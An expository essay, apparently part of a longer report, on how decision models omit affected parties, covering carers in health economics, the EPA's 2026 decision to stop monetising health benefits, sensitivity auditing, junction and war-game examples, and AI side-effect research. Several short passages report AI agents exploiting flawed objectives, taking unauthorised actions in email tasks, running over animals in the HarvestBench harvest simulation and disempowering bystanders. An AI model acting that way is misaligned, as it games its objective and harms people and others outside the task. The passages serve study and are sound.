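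Real optimisers don't reach a mathematical limit, but there is some experimental evidence of the same problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often score higher on a flawed objective and lower on the true one. Designers also can't avoid the problem just by taking more care. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare objectives with contracts, which people routinely leave incomplete because foreseeing everything would be impossible or too expensive.

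### Family carers in health economics

Health economics offers some evidence of how often real analyses leave people out and how much difference it makes. *Caring for Carers* reports estimates that informal care, the unpaid help patients get from family and friends, is worth about as much as all paid care.

Many analyses leave out informal care, such as care from family members. Krol, Papenburg and van Exel (2015) looked at 100 economic evaluations of treatments for four conditions for which this care is likely to matter, including Alzheimer's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and found that only 23 included it. According to *On spillovers in economic evaluations*, official bodies in England, France, Ireland and the Netherlands are developing guidance on including effects on other people's health, while those in Australia and New Zealand recommend leaving them out.

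These studies usually report the extra cost of a treatment for each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) it adds, where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a health service pays up to $50,000 per QALY. It would reject a dementia treatment that costs $60,000 more than usual care and adds one QALY. If the treatment also saves the family care worth $21,000, counting that saving lowers the cost to $39,000 per QALY, and the service would accept it. If the treatment cost only $45,000 more than usual care, counting the family's saving would lower the figure by a larger percentage, but the service would accept the treatment either way.

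The 35% change in this example is realistic for some conditions. In the studies of Alzheimer's disease and children's treatments covered by *Measuring and valuing spillover effects in caregivers and families*, including families reduced the cost per QALY by 31% to 42%. In over a third of cases, this moved the result across a commonly used threshold. In a smaller group of studies, the cost per QALY rose because the treatment put more work or strain on the family. Omitting families can make a treatment look either worse or better than it is.

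These percentages probably overstate the effect across medicine, since researchers are more likely to measure carers' losses when they expect them to be large. Krol and colleagues recalculated the results of the studies that included informal care and found that it made only a modest difference in most, though a large one in some. In the trial described in *Rehabilitation and Care After Hip Fracture*, 91% of patients received care from relatives, yet leaving out that care and waiting time didn't change the cost per QALY of about €160,000, so the programme looked like poor value either way. The number of people an analysis omits is therefore a poor guide to whether the omission changes the decision.

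### The EPA and deaths from air pollution

In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules prevent by reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5). The EPA (2026) announced this in its economic analysis of new limits on emissions from gas turbines. The agency will still estimate the tons of pollution and the costs to industry. ABC News (2026) reported that Lee Zeldin, who runs the agency, said it would still consider lives saved.

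The EPA had previously valued avoided deaths by what people will pay for a small reduction in risk. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) gives the example of people who would pay $10 on average to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together, 100,000 such people would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so economists call that $1 million the value of a statistical life.

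The EPA said it stopped mainly because its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It had often used an average benefit for each ton of pollution avoided, although the harm from a ton depends on the weather and on who lives downwind. The agency also argued that the effects had become more uncertain as pollution fell, and it questioned whether to count benefits in places that already meet national air standards.

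Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had published ranges and tests of its assumptions for decades, and that expert panels had repeatedly approved its methods. They also point out that costs to industry are uncertain, yet the agency gives them in dollars and discusses their uncertainty in only six lines. Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office under President Biden, suggested giving a range of estimates (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). The law professor Richard Revesz said that assuming there is no harm doesn't mean there is none (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026).

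The critics have the better argument about method, because an uncertain benefit can still support a clear decision. The EPA estimated in 2024 that stricter limits on fine particles could bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Even if that high estimate was ten times too large, the benefits would still far exceed the costs.

The EPA calculates that the turbine rule will save operators between $33.8 million and $87.0 million, at a 3% discount rate, and describes the rule as cost saving. The rule tightens the limits on nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone and fine particles, for some turbines and relaxes them for certain large, efficient ones. The agency's yearly figures to 2032 add up to either a fall of 765 tons in total emissions or a rise of 220 tons, depending on how many of the large turbines operators build. So the rule doesn't clearly pass even the sign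 test. The savings also include 30 years of fuel for each large turbine, while the emissions figures stop in 2032.

A break-even test can assess the relaxed limits without putting a dollar value on a death. If operators build two of the large turbines every five years, an average year's construction saves them $10.4 million over the turbines' lifetime and adds 47 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the turbines pollute at the same rate for 30 years and the pollution is discounted at 3%, as the savings are, the break-even point is about $11,300 of harm per ton. Above that, the harm from the relaxed limits exceeds the savings. The EPA could have published this figure alongside a range of damage estimates and let readers judge.

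Other rules have larger effects. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants, which would also have reduced ordinary air pollution. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the lost health benefits alone are worth more than twice the savings the EPA expects from the repeal. If that is right, leaving out health changes the repeal from a net loss to a net gain. Resources for the Future also published Hubbell and Krupnick's criticism, and Hubbell worked on both, so they are not independent. But the estimate would have to be more than double the true value for the conclusion to change.

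### Why ordinary sensitivity analysis can't find a missing party

Modellers often check their results with sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs to see how much the answer changes. The city's engineers might vary the number of vehicles from 900 to 1,500. If plan L still saved 6 seconds per vehicle, it would win by 1.5 to 2.5 vehicle-hours. They could then vary the speeds and the time lost at each signal change, and might find that plan L won every time. The result would look reliable even though every run gave no weight to pedestrians' waiting time.

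Varying all the inputs at once, as experts recommend, wouldn't help, because pedestrians' waiting time isn't one of the inputs. Sensitivity analysis could even lead to a worse decision. If the engineers varied the length of the crossing phase, they would probably find that cutting it from 10 seconds to 7 reduced total delay, and they might report this as an improvement. In 7 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.2 metres per second would cover only 8.4 metres of the 12-metre crossing.

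Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, proposed sensitivity auditing to deal with this. It covers the whole process of making and using a model, including who chose the question and why. They give seven rules, which an auditor could apply to the junction like this:

| Rule, in short | Question about the junction |
|---|---|
| Check whether the model is being used as rhetoric | Had the city already chosen plan L before it ran the model? |
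| Hunt for assumptions | Why does the crossing phase last 10 seconds? |
| Look for uncertainty that someone has played down | How reliable are the delays of 30 and 36 seconds? |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | How many pedestrians would reverse the ranking? |
| Aim for transparency | Can residents get the model and run it themselves? |
| Do the right sums | Why add up the delay to vehicles and not to people? |
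| Focus on the key question and explore all the assumptions together | Which plan is best if the numbers of drivers, passengers and pedestrians all vary? |

The rule about doing the right sums is the most useful for finding missing parties. It guards against what some analysts call a type III error, which here means framing a problem so that it excludes people with a legitimate interest in it. Saltelli and colleagues also warn that analysts tend to study the uncertainties that are easiest to study.

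Their example of a badly framed model is the safety analysis for a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The modellers treated the rock as uniform, although it had cracks, and assumed that between 0.02 and 1 millimetre of water a year would seep through it. Later evidence suggested about 3 metres. Trying every value in the assumed range would not have revealed the cracks, just as varying the number of vehicles in a model doesn't reveal that it leaves out a pedestrian.

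Looking for assumptions can also show that a precise result depends on weak ones. A Dutch institute calculated that overhead power lines caused 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Researchers who later examined the calculation identified 35 assumptions, and those likely to matter most were among the least well supported. The most influential was that power lines cause the disease at all, which the government had asked the institute to assume.

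Sensitivity auditing supports part of the EPA's position, since Saltelli and colleagues object to figures that look more precise than the evidence allows. But they also describe industries exaggerating uncertainty to delay regulation, so an auditor would have to examine doubts about the benefits as critically as claims of precision. The auditor should apply the same standard to the costs.

Saltelli and colleagues accept that their method can introduce its own framing errors. They want the people a model affects to take part in the audit, along with experts from other fields. But somebody first has to identify the affected people, so the audit still depends on the independent list.

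## Repairing the model or narrowing its claims

When including a missing party could change the decision, the modeller can add a term to the objective function, set a constraint, add an agent that responds, report the harm separately, or limit which decisions people may use the model for. The choice depends mostly on how the party is missing and whether its losses are the kind that other people's gains can outweigh.

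### Five repairs

Adding a term for the omitted party to the objective function suits losses that people ordinarily trade against each other, such as a minute of one person's time against a minute of another's. The term affects every comparison, including those between options nobody has thought of yet, so software that searches thousands of plans can't shift losses onto that party without worsening the plan's score. But the modeller has to choose a weight for the term, and a large enough gain elsewhere will always outweigh the party's loss.

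A constraint rejects any option that harms a party beyond a set level, however much others would gain. It suits threats to life, health or basic rights. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reverses the order of the slack method described earlier, so that the agent first rules out actions that would cause unacceptable harm to others, then pursues its own objective among the rest. But a constraint ignores harm below the limit. If nobody may wait more than 90 seconds, the model treats a wait of 89 seconds like no wait at all.

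If a model treats a party as unresponsive, the modeller can add an agent whose behaviour changes with its circumstances. This would have corrected the reservoir company's plan, but only because the villagers could sue, so the modeller usually needs to add a term or a constraint as well. The modeller also needs evidence about how people behave, because a bad guess could do more damage than the omission.

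A modeller can list a harm as an unpriced entry, reported in its own units beside the total, for example "wakes 14 people a night". This suits harms that can be measured but that people disagree about how to weigh. Reporting the harm separately can reveal differences that a single score would hide. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. It checked for unauthorised actions, such as contacting the wrong person, separately from task completion. Among models that finished tasks about equally often, the rate of violations varied by a factor of 4.7.

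Sometimes a model can't be repaired in time, and the modeller has to write down which decisions it may not be used to make. A useful limit specifies the decision, the omitted party and the evidence that would lift it. Stating the limit is honest and takes little work, but it helps only if the decision-makers read it, so it belongs on the same page as the result. If it rules out the decision they have to make, they need another model or a different kind of argument.

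If the model merges a party with another group, the modeller needs to separate them before doing any of these, because the modeller can't protect a group while its losses are averaged with another group's.

### Repairing the junction model

At the junction, waiting time belongs in the objective function. Most people are drivers at some times and pedestrians at others, and the city already trades one driver's delay against another's. Being stranded in front of traffic is a different kind of loss, so time to cross belongs in a constraint. The repaired problem is to minimise

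$$D_{\text{vehicles}} + w\,D_{\text{pedestrians}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \ge \frac{12}{0.8} = 15$$

where both delays are in person-hours, *w* is the weight on pedestrians' time, and *g* is the length of the crossing phase in seconds. The city also stops counting vehicles and counts the 1,800 people inside them, assuming that they are spread evenly.

Suppose the engineers re-run the model with these changes, allow other cycle lengths, and get plan M, which has an 80-second cycle. The vehicle delays here are invented, and the pedestrians' waits come from the earlier formula.

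| In each hour | Plan L | Plan M | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to vehicles | 10.6 vehicle-hours | 11.6 vehicle-hours | 14.2 vehicle-hours |
| Delay to people in vehicles | 15.9 person-hours | 17.4 person-hours | 21.3 person-hours |
| Pedestrians' waiting time | 7.7 person-hours | 4.4 person-hours | 2.8 person-hours |
| Total with equal weights | 23.6 person-hours | 21.8 person-hours | 24.1 person-hours |

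Plan M is best with equal weights, and stays best for any weight on pedestrians' time between about 0.46 and 2.5. If the engineers had added pedestrians but kept counting vehicles, plan S would have ranked ahead of plan L instead of behind it.

The city can also measure how many residents each plan wakes at night and report that number beside the total. It doesn't know how many drivers would change route, so it might attach this limit: "These results compare signal plans at this junction. They do not show which plan is best for people on the side streets, because the model assumes that no driver changes route." The limit should also mention people who walk at 0.5 metres per second, who would still be in the road when a 15-second phase ends.

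### Parties nobody has named

The modeller can't write a term for someone nobody has thought of, but the city can make its mistakes easier to discover and undo. It can change signal timings back in an afternoon, but it would be stuck with a flyover for decades. When two options score about the same, the one that is easier to reverse is safer for anyone the model leaves out. The city can also run the new plan as a trial and ask for complaints.

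Complaints are an imperfect guide. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that the feedback from which an AI system learns about its side effects may be biased, delayed or both. Drivers who use the junction daily will probably complain first, and the man who gave up crossing there two years ago won't complain at all. The city should instead count who crosses before and during the trial, and ask at the day centre whether anyone has started or stopped going out.

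AI researchers have tried to design an agent's objective to protect unknown parties. Some reward the agent for leaving the world in a good state for others, and some penalise it for losing its own abilities.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, take the first approach. Their agent learns by reinforcement learning and finishes its task before anyone else acts. The designers give it a set of value functions, each of which assigns a number to every state in which the agent might leave the world. The number is the total reward that somebody could expect from then on. Since the designers don't know which value functions are right, each one has a probability. On its last step, the agent receives

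$$\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

$r_1$ is the agent's ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and ending in *s′*, $P(V)$ is the probability of value function *V*, and γ discounts later rewards. Of the two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ weights the agent's own reward and $\alpha_2$ weights other people's futures. On earlier steps the agent receives only its own reward, multiplied by $\alpha_1$. If $\alpha_2$ is zero, what happens to others has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

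The formula above averages the value functions. A worst-case version uses the lowest of their values instead. A no-harm version counts each value only up to its level at the start, $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so the agent loses reward for making someone worse off but gains none for making someone better off.

Suppose a robot has finished with the only trolley in a long warehouse. Ana and Ben work at one end and Carol near the other, and each is equally likely to need the trolley next. Each person values a parking place for the trolley at minus the number of minutes they must walk to reach it.

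| Where the robot leaves the trolley | Ana | Ben | Carol | Average | Worst case | No-harm average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was at the start | −6 | −6 | −2 | −4.67 | −6 | **−4.67** |
| Halfway | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | **−4** | −5.33 |
| Beside Ana and Ben | 0 | 0 | −8 | **−2.67** | −8 | −6.67 |

The trolley ends up in a different place under each version. The average version favours the majority, the worst-case version favours whoever would walk furthest, and the no-harm version leaves the trolley where it is because moving it would make Carol worse off. Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern in a gridworld, a simple simulated world of squares, where the agent had to leave a doll for others to play with.

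Alamdari and colleagues note that under the no-harm version, an agent might still do harm and then do just enough good to cancel it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out another problem: when outcomes are compared with the starting state, the agent may lose reward for changes it didn't cause, as the robot would if someone else broke the trolley's wheel.

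Another of the 2021 tests shows what the coefficients do. Two agents, acting at the same time, each had to build a box in a factory that opened with a single key. The first agent, whose own coefficient was 1, learned its behaviour, and the second followed fixed rules.

| Weight on the second agent, $\alpha_2$ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
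| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave the second almost no weight, it left with the key. Returning the key lost the first agent 1 point and saved the second 90, so a weight just above 1/90 was enough to make the first agent return it. With a weight above 1, the first agent let the second use the key first, which moved 8 points from the first to the second and left the total unchanged. A very small weight therefore prevented nearly all the damage here, although that depends on the first agent losing so little by avoiding the harm.

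A large weight on one party can also hurt another. In a third gridworld, the shortest path to the exit crossed a neighbour's garden, and she lost 20 whenever someone walked through it. With a weight of 1 on her losses, the agent walked around the garden. With a weight of 10, it spent 50 on a fence, which also kept out a third person and made his walk longer.

The method is attractive to an auditor because the designers don't need to know who the others are. A value function for "anyone who needs the key next" protects a stranger as well as a colleague. But somebody still has to put the right interests into the set. Suppose the warehouse also employs Dev, who works beside Carol, is as likely as the others to need the trolley, and takes three times as long to walk anywhere. If the trolley ends up beside Ana and Ben, he is 24 minutes away. Including him would make all three versions leave the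 trolley where it was. If he is left out, the robot that uses the average still parks it at the far end, and the worst-case version, though it sounds more cautious, considers only the worst case among the people already in the set.

Alamdari and colleagues say they did not try to work out how to obtain a realistic distribution. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, all of which could miss the same people as the original model. They also warn that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, and that someone could use the same coefficients to make an agent harm others on purpose.

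Including every affected person in a model isn't enough if its states omit facts that matter to them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot chef in a student kitchen that must leave milk for others and avoid contaminating food for people with allergies. If the robot's states record the milk but not traces of nuts, a clean knife and a contaminated one produce the same state. No value function over those states can then account for the risk to a student with a nut allergy, however large the coefficient on her welfare.

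### Protecting the agent's own options

Other methods protect what the agent itself could do later, so they don't need a list of interests. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for still being able to complete other tasks after the current one. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it, so it loses reward even though nobody specified that vases matter.

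This reward alone can make an agent interfere with people. If someone is eating, any future task that needs the food will soon become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the food away. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's behavior with a baseline, such as doing nothing, and ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway. In their gridworld tests, the agent interfered without a baseline but avoided both interference and side effects with one. They leave open how to choose the baseline, and the right choice isn't always obvious.

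*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests a method that penalises an agent for any change, up or down, in its ability to reach other goals, compared with doing nothing. The tests used a much larger simulated world, where side effects meant disturbing patterns of living cells, and a single automatically generated goal stood in for the other goals. On one task, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of the side effects. On another, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. The method may have worked where it did because destroying things makes many different goals harder for an agent to reach. If so, it might protect people nobody has listed, as long as they need the same things as the agent.

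The effect of an action on a robot's own abilities and future tasks often doesn't reflect its effect on people. A robot that can climb over boxes loses no abilities by leaving one in a doorway, but a wheelchair user on the other side can't get out. Filling a room with dust may not restrict any of the robot's future tasks, because it doesn't breathe.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured something closer to the wheelchair user's loss. They trained a simulated assistant to help one user in a small gridworld with a bystander present, then checked how much the bystander's actions still influenced what happened next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained one reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on its abilities and objective. The figure was highest when the assistant tried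 to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place. In another case, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, which the assistant never moved because the user had no need to go there.

Adding the bystander's influence to the assistant's objective increased that influence in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less, and Yang and colleagues found no correct answer to how much weight to give each person. Their repair also requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, so the designer must again identify each bystander first.

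Protecting people from each agent separately may not be enough either. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) deals with robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. For example, two delivery robots might each leave room to pass in a corridor but block it when they stop side by side.

### Letting affected people change the model

A city could ask some pedestrians to help build the model instead of trying to imagine every pedestrian's value function. Pedestrians know where people cross, what they do when the wait is too long, and which losses a survey would miss. They may also propose options the engineers hadn't considered. Only they can consent to a risk or refuse it, and an estimate of their preferences can't replace that decision.

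The English town of Pickering shows how this can work. Its 2007 flood reached 48 homes and businesses, according to PreventionWeb's *Bridging the gap between flood science and communities*, and the Environment Agency had already drawn up hard engineering plans in 2003. Researchers then worked on the problem with local people. *Coproducing flood risk knowledge* (Landström, Whatmore and colleagues, 2011) reports that sharing knowledge and skills in this group produced a new computer model. According to FDSD, an organisation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, the resulting scheme used leaky dams upstream and a large earth bank inspired by one that medieval monks had built nearby. The town had flooded four times between 1999 and 2007, but heavy rain at Christmas 2015 did not flood it.

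One storm is a weak test of the dams and the bank, and it didn't test the method used to design them. Engineers working alone might have reached the same design. The case does show that residents can help change a model's contents as well as comment on its results.

Local knowledge can matter even when a group has been studied many times. Shaikh (2023) describes modelling with a heavily researched marginalised community, and found that working with its members connected scattered findings to how people lived. In Michail (2025), young people with experience of self-harm or suicidal behaviour helped modellers understand what led to it, while people who knew the regional health system influenced the model's structure and assumptions. By its own account, that study is one of very few evaluations of such a project. There is good reason to think participants supply missing knowledge, but much less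 evidence on whether the resulting decisions are better.

Participation may also stop below the level where people make the important decisions. *Participation in modeling social ecological systems across scales* (2025) reviewed 79 studies of farming and forestry and found that most participation took place at lower spatial levels. A farmer might therefore help describe a field in a model whose regional rules someone else wrote.

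Timing matters for the same reason. If the city invites residents to comment after the engineers have chosen the objective function and reduced the options to two, the residents can no longer get waiting time included in the total. Landström and colleagues cite the sociologist Brian Wynne, who thought it futile to use public dialogue to produce trust in science. A late consultation can leave residents worse off than no consultation, because the city can then claim that they took part.

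Unequal power can distort participation even when it starts early and is sincere. A shopkeepers' association can send the same well-prepared person to every meeting, while a night-shift cleaner may be able to attend only one. Separate meetings, payment for people's time and interviews at home can reduce this imbalance. The auditor can also ask for a list of what participants proposed and what changed as a result. If the list shows that older residents asked for a longer crossing phase but got only a new leaflet, they had little influence.

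Some laws give affected people more than a chance to comment. *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar et al., 2024) describes India's 2013 land acquisition law, which requires the consent of 80% of affected families when the state acquires land for a private company for a public purpose. A company can't satisfy that rule by holding a meeting and ignoring what people say there. But up to a fifth of the families can still lose their land against their will, and they may be the ones who lose most.

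### Should a harm have a price?

Several of these repairs put a harm on the same scale as a benefit, and some people think this misdescribes the harm. Elizabeth Anderson argued in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, and that a price captures only one of them. On this view, someone who would need $10,000 to accept a danger hasn't shown that the danger and the money are interchangeable. What people would pay also depends on how much money they have. If the city enters "5 minutes" for stranding a slow walker, it treats her fear and danger as equivalent to someone else's 5-minute wait.

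One argument for pricing harms is that a harm without a price is often counted as zero. Richard Revesz and Michael Livermore argued in *Retaking Rationality* (2008) that opponents of cost-benefit analysis had let people who wanted weaker regulation set its rules. The EPA's decision to stop valuing avoided deaths in dollars supports their concern, because the agency kept valuing the costs to industry in dollars.

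*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from an experiment with AI agents. Nine language models steered tractors through a simulated harvest. Hitting a rock carried a penalty of 10 units of fuel, and every model avoided almost all the rocks. Driving over an animal carried no penalty, while going around it usually used 2 units of fuel. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six models with reasoning switched on drove over the animals in more than 84% of encounters.

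Telling the models that the team would also be judged on its morality, without attaching a penalty, brought the rate below 6% in five of those six models. But adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised the rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The game's instructions also said that driving over an animal carried no penalty, which is stronger than not mentioning a penalty, and councillors reading a report may behave differently from language models.

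A constraint such as the minimum crossing time protects slow walkers without explicitly setting a value on their safety. Defenders of explicit values reply that every limit implies one. Suppose a 24-second phase would add 3 person-hours of delay an hour and let 6 more people cross safely. If the council keeps the 15-second phase, it is refusing to delay others by a total of 30 minutes for each of those 6 people. That figure correctly describes the choice, but it doesn't show why the council made it. The council may have planned a traffic island instead, or may not have thought about those 6 people.

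The calculation is still worth publishing in both forms. Beside the total, the council should see that 6 people an hour can't cross in time, and that each would have to count as 30 minutes of delay to justify a change. If it decides against the change, it should record why. The council can then consider the harm without treating a stranded person as equivalent to half an hour in traffic.

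## Checking war games and scenario exercises

The result of a war game depends on who plays it, whereas the city's engineers can run the junction model twice and get the same answer. Players take the parts of commanders or governments and respond to an invented crisis. Umpires or fixed rules then determine the results of those moves, a step called adjudication. Scenario exercises can be less structured, and in some a group only writes stories about possible futures and discusses what to do in each.

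Many war games and scenario exercises have no written objective function. The ranking of options may come from a score, the umpires' closing remarks or what the players remember afterwards. A party can therefore appear in the written materials but drop out during play, or be missing from the materials until a player asks about it. So the auditor should read the materials and also watch the game or get a record of it.

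### Roles, story, adjudication and score

In a hypothetical war game, Blue's forces are trying to recapture a port from Red, and 200,000 people live in the surrounding city. The designers could leave these residents out of four parts of the game.

The roles are the quickest to check. The auditor compares the list of players with an independent list of affected parties, then asks who speaks for each party that has no player and what that person is allowed to do. An adviser who may only answer questions about the residents has much less influence than a mayor who can open shelters, negotiate with both sides or tell people to leave.

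The background story is the briefing that players read before they start. The auditor can underline every mention of the residents and note whether they appear as people with something to lose, or only as an obstacle or a source of labour. The auditor should also check when the story ends. A game that ends when Blue takes the port leaves out anyone who dies the following month because the water pumps have no electricity.

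The auditor can check the adjudication by submitting a test move that would kill many residents but have no military effect, such as shelling a block of flats beside an empty road. If the umpires answer "no effect", the game has no way to record harm to residents. The auditor should also check whether the game allows residents to react. If 60,000 of them flee along the only road into the city, they could delay Blue's column by four days.

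A war game's score is the closest thing it has to an objective function. Suppose the Blue side starts with 100 points and loses 2 for each day the operation takes and 1 for every 10 of its soldiers killed. Blue has a fast plan that begins with heavy shelling and a slow plan that advances street by street without it.

| | Fast plan | Slow plan |
|---|---|---|
| Days to take the port | 5 | 12 |
| Blue soldiers killed | 200 | 240 |
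| Blue's score | 70 | 52 |
| Residents killed (not in the score) | 1,500 | 300 |

The fast plan scores 18 points more than the slow plan but kills 1,200 more residents. The slow plan would therefore win if each resident's death lowered Blue's score by more than 18 / 1,200 = 0.015 points. A soldier's death lowers it by 0.1 points, so the break-even weight for a resident's death is 15% of a soldier's. If the fleeing residents delay the fast plan by four days, its lead shrinks to 10 points and the break-even weight falls to about 8%.

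As in other decision models, correcting one part of an exercise doesn't correct the others. A player can argue well as the mayor and still have no effect on the outcome if the umpires have no rule for what she does. The umpires can also announce 1,500 deaths, get no response from the players, and then declare the fast plan the winner.

### Weapons as the point of reference

The way people talk about a war can reveal what they are counting, even when there is no written score. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) describes a year she spent among American nuclear strategists. She was one of 48 college teachers at a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons in 1984, then stayed on at the host university's centre for defence technology and arms control. She attended lectures, talked with analysts and interviewed graduate students at different stages of their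 training. She also learned the strategists' language and recorded how it changed her own thinking.

Cohn noticed that the strategists used words that kept the victims out of sight, though she liked many of them and didn't think they were cold-blooded. They spoke of "surgically clean" strikes on an enemy's weapons, although government estimates of the deaths from such an attack ranged from 2 million to 50 million. "Survivability" referred to weapons, and "fratricide" meant one warhead destroying another from the same side.

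She came to think that the problem was more fundamental than vocabulary. Her main example is a 1985 magazine article about an arms control proposal under which every missile would carry a single warhead. Destroying one enemy missile in its silo takes about two warheads, so an attacker would use two missiles for each one it destroyed. The article concluded that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed."

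The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and one side attacks the other's silos.

| Warheads on each missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Attacker's missiles left | Other side's missiles left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 0 |

In the first row the attacker has fewer missiles left, so by this count it has lost. Cohn pointed out that a thousand nuclear explosions would just have devastated the other country, while the attacker's territory was untouched. The table would be the same if nobody lived in either country, and the calculation made sense to her only when she asked what its point of reference was and saw that it was the weapons.

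More vivid language wouldn't fix this. A strategist could say "mass murder" instead of "collateral damage" and still leave the dead out of the calculation.

A strategist could reply that the table is only meant to show when a government might be tempted to strike first, and that predicting this well helps to protect everyone. This is a fair defence of the table as a forecast, but not of the claim that the attacked country has come off better. The forecast also assumes that leaders care mainly about missiles. A leader who cares about cities might not attack in the second case either, if even a few bombers or submarines could strike back.

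Cohn's evidence is limited because she was a single observer in one professional circle, didn't count how often people spoke in these ways, and had no comparison group. She also doubted that the language drove decisions, and suspected that officials more often used it to justify choices they had made for other reasons. If so, adding people to the strategists' calculations might change the justification without changing the policy. Her evidence is stronger on how the language affects the person using it, since she found she could talk about nuclear weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

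Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, reports a similar experience. She studies nuclear strategy and first read Cohn's paper as a student in 2016. Years later, she caught herself feeling frustrated with outsiders who recoiled from the jargon and fell silent, although she thought recoiling was probably the normal response. She also defends the strategists on some points, arguing that every field has its own language, that most people in this one want to prevent nuclear war, and that the work probably requires some emotional distance.

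According to Larkin, American scholars of nuclear politics praise Cohn's paper and assign it to students, but tend to keep similar approaches at the margins of their research. Larkin's essay is a sympathetic reflection and doesn't test the claims Cohn made in 1987. She leaves open how the language distorts decisions and whether it makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons.

An auditor can still apply Cohn's question to the game's final report by finding each use of "survived", "lost" and "worse off" and writing down who or what it describes. If the answer is always a ship, a brigade or a missile, the residents are probably missing from the score too.

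### How military models represent civilians

A more ordinary reason for leaving civilians out is that modellers know little about them. For a dissertation at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, Wong (2006) reviewed recent urban campaigns to identify which actions by non-combatants had affected American operations. She found that defence analysts, including those who build military models, had done little systematic research on civilian behaviour. Without such research, a modeller who wants to include a crowd has little basis for deciding what it will do.

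Wong recommended adding civilians in layers, starting with population density and other basic facts about who lives where, then simple behaviours, then complex ones. In the port game, the first layer would show how many people live near the power station. A simple behaviour might be running from shellfire, and a complex one might be neighbours organising a convoy or deciding which side to help.

She proposed agent-based models for simulating large numbers of civilians. She also suggested adding the simulated civilians to existing models, which were designed to set one armed force against another. The alternative was to wait for new models of urban combat, which could take years to build, test and accredit.

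These layers correct different faults. A population map puts residents in the game, and rules of behaviour let them respond, but neither makes their deaths count towards the result. Wong argued for including civilians partly because they affect whether American forces achieve their objectives. A modeller could follow all her advice and still treat a fleeing family only as traffic on Blue's road, which would leave the family an uncounted party.

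Real incidents can show a designer which mistakes a game ought to make possible. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, draw on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the previous two decades. Their organisation, CNA, is a non-profit that does research for the US Navy and other agencies. They describe four kinds of failure:

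- somebody often knew a detail that would have stopped the attack, but it didn't reach the people who needed it;
- forces understood the civilians around them poorly, because they put more effort into tracking threats and their own units;
- people acted on assumptions without evidence;
- forces often had ways to reduce the harm but did not always consider them.

A designer can build the first failure into the port game by telling only one junior player that families are sheltering in a school. The umpires then see whether the information reaches the player who chooses the targets. If every player knows where all the civilians are, the game can't reproduce a common cause of civilian deaths.

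Lewis and colleagues also say that the US military's own assessments tend to underestimate civilian harm. If a designer takes casualty rates from official records, the game may therefore undercount deaths among residents, even when its rules and score include them.

### A game about protecting civilians

CNA later ran a game that made harm to civilians its main subject. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame*, by Lewis, Olson and colleagues (CNA, 2026), describes two and a half days of play, followed by a debriefing, in Honolulu in February 2025. The 25 participants came from the US military's Indo-Pacific Command, its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and other parts of the defence department.

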